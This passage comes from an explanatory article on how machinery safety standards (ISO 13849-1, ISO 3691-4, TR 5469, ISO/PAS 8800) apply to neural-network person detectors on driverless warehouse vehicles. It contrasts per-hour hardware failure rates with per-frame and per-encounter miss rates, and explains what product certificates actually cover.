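ISO 10218 would apply to the warehouse vehicle only if it carried a robot arm. The standard requires the maker to identify each safety function, such as a protective stop, assign it a required reliability, and verify it through tests, inspection and analysis. These methods can show that the arm stops when the controller receives a stop signal, but they don't show how often a network will send that signal when a person approaches.

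ISO 3691-4, which is closer to the example, requires person detection to reach performance level d, a reliability level defined in ISO 13849-1. It specifies tests with cylinders that stand in for parts of the body. These tests suit a laser scanner, which reacts to anything in its path. A network trained to recognise people might correctly ignore a cylinder and fail the test. If its makers also trained it to detect cylinders, it could pass and still miss a person crouching in the dark.

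TR 5469 deals directly with learned components and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report separately considers how the system uses the AI, because a network that can trigger or withhold a safety action needs stronger evidence than one that can't affect safety. A deep network that alone decides whether to brake would be in Class II at best, and its maker would have to show that the additional methods work.

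ISO/PAS 8800 is the most detailed of these documents, although it doesn't apply to warehouse vehicles. The developer derives requirements for the AI component from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle. The developer then specifies the range of inputs and the data needed to represent them, tests the component, analyses the remaining errors and monitors the component in use. An assurance argument connects these results, much as in AMLAS. A warehouse robot company could use the specification as a guide, but following it would give no presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

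None of these standards sets a minimum accuracy for a person detector or a minimum score for a test adequacy signal, so a company can't cite them to justify a recall of 95% or a neuron coverage of 80%. A single minimum for all robots would make little sense, since the two robot arms tested in simulation failed at very different rates with equally accurate detectors.

### Failures per hour and misses per frame

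The reliability levels in ISO 13849-1 are defined by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which is different from the rate at which a detector misses frames. Performance level d requires this probability to be at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶, so fewer than one failure in a million hours. If a person is always in view, a detector that processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and misses 1 in 1,000 will miss 36 frames an hour. Counting each missed frame as a dangerous failure would make the detector seem 36 million times too unreliable.

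That comparison is invalid because the performance level concerns failures of the control system, such as a broken wire, a stuck relay or a faulty processor. Engineers calculate the probability of these failures from the failure rates of the parts, the use of duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-checks detect. The calculation includes no failure rate for software, so the standard addresses software faults by setting requirements for how developers specify, write and test it. When a network misses a person in dim light, every part may be working as designed. A camera system could therefore meet level d for its hardware and still be bad at detecting people.

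The vehicle can also miss a person in one frame and still detect them in time to stop. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second, should react to anyone within four metres, and needs one metre to stop. It then has three metres, or two seconds, to detect the person. At 10 frames per second, that is 20 frames, and if the vehicle brakes at the first detection, it fails only if it misses the person in all 20.

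If the network had a 0.001 chance of missing a person in each frame and the misses were independent, the chance of 20 consecutive misses would be 0.001²⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. No real system is that reliable, so the assumption of independence is wrong. A network that misses someone in the glare of a loading door will probably miss them in the next frame too.

At the other extreme, the detector might find the person in every frame of 999 encounters and in no frame of the thousandth. Its miss rate would still be 1 in 1,000 per frame, but it would also be 1 in 1,000 per encounter. With five encounters an hour, it would fail to detect a person once every 200 hours.

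| How the misses occur | Missed frames | Missed encounters | Missed encounters per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| In whole encounters | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |

Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes, and a per-frame test score isn't enough to tell where. The hourly rate in the last column describes events that can injure a person, but it isn't directly comparable with level d, because a broken part can stay broken until someone repairs it, while a miss may end with the encounter, and some people will step out of the way.

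Tracking software, which links detections across frames, changes the calculation again. If the vehicle braked at every detection and the detector had a false positive in 1 of 1,000 frames, it would stop needlessly about 36 times an hour. Requiring detections in two consecutive frames would reduce this to about once in 28 hours if the false positives were independent. But this rule also makes it slightly easier to miss a person, because the vehicle wouldn't brake for someone detected only in every second frame. A tracker can also fill short gaps by assuming that a person detected a moment ago is still there, but this doesn't help if the detector misses the person for the whole encounter. The Tempe crash showed that trackers can also add errors of their own.

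If a company nevertheless wanted fewer than one missed encounter in a million hours, at five encounters an hour, the detector would have to miss fewer than 1 in 5 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 million independent encounters without a miss, under the bound for error-free tests used for the underwater robot. One vehicle would need more than 340 years of continuous operation, and a fleet of 100 would need over three years, all with the same network and in representative conditions. Testing the network alone is therefore not a practical way to show that it meets that rate.

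### What certificates cover

Companies can get much closer with a second sensor that works differently. Driverless warehouse vehicles have traditionally relied on safety laser scanners, which send out light pulses and stop the vehicle when anything within a set distance reflects them. The scanner doesn't have to recognise a person, so unusual clothing or a crouching posture matters much less. If the scanner provides all the protection that the risk assessment requires, the maker can use the camera network for convenience, such as slowing the vehicle earlier near people. The network's errors then matter only if they can interfere with the scanner or cause some other hazard.

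A scanner typically measures in a flat plane near the floor and can miss an object that overhangs the plane. Cameras can help with this without a neural network. The German sensor company SICK sells the safeVisionary2, a 3D camera certified to performance level c, one level below d. It measures how long light takes to return from each point and reports whether anything has entered a protected space. The certificate therefore covers detecting objects at a distance, but not telling a person from a pallet.

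A public certificate for a learned network that performs the protective stop by itself is hard to find. Many camera products use neural networks to warn forklift drivers about pedestrians, but a warning, unlike a protective stop, leaves the decision to the driver. A buyer can't infer much from the word "certified", because a certificate might cover only the electronics, the company's development process or the software that runs the network.

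A useful certificate for the warehouse vehicle would identify the exact version of the network and name the stop as the certified function. It would also state the light levels, distances, clothing and postures for which the assessor accepted the evidence, and the rate at which whole encounters may go undetected. If the assessor had accepted evidence only from bright aisles, the certificate would not support using the vehicle in dim ones, even if its hardware met performance level d in both.
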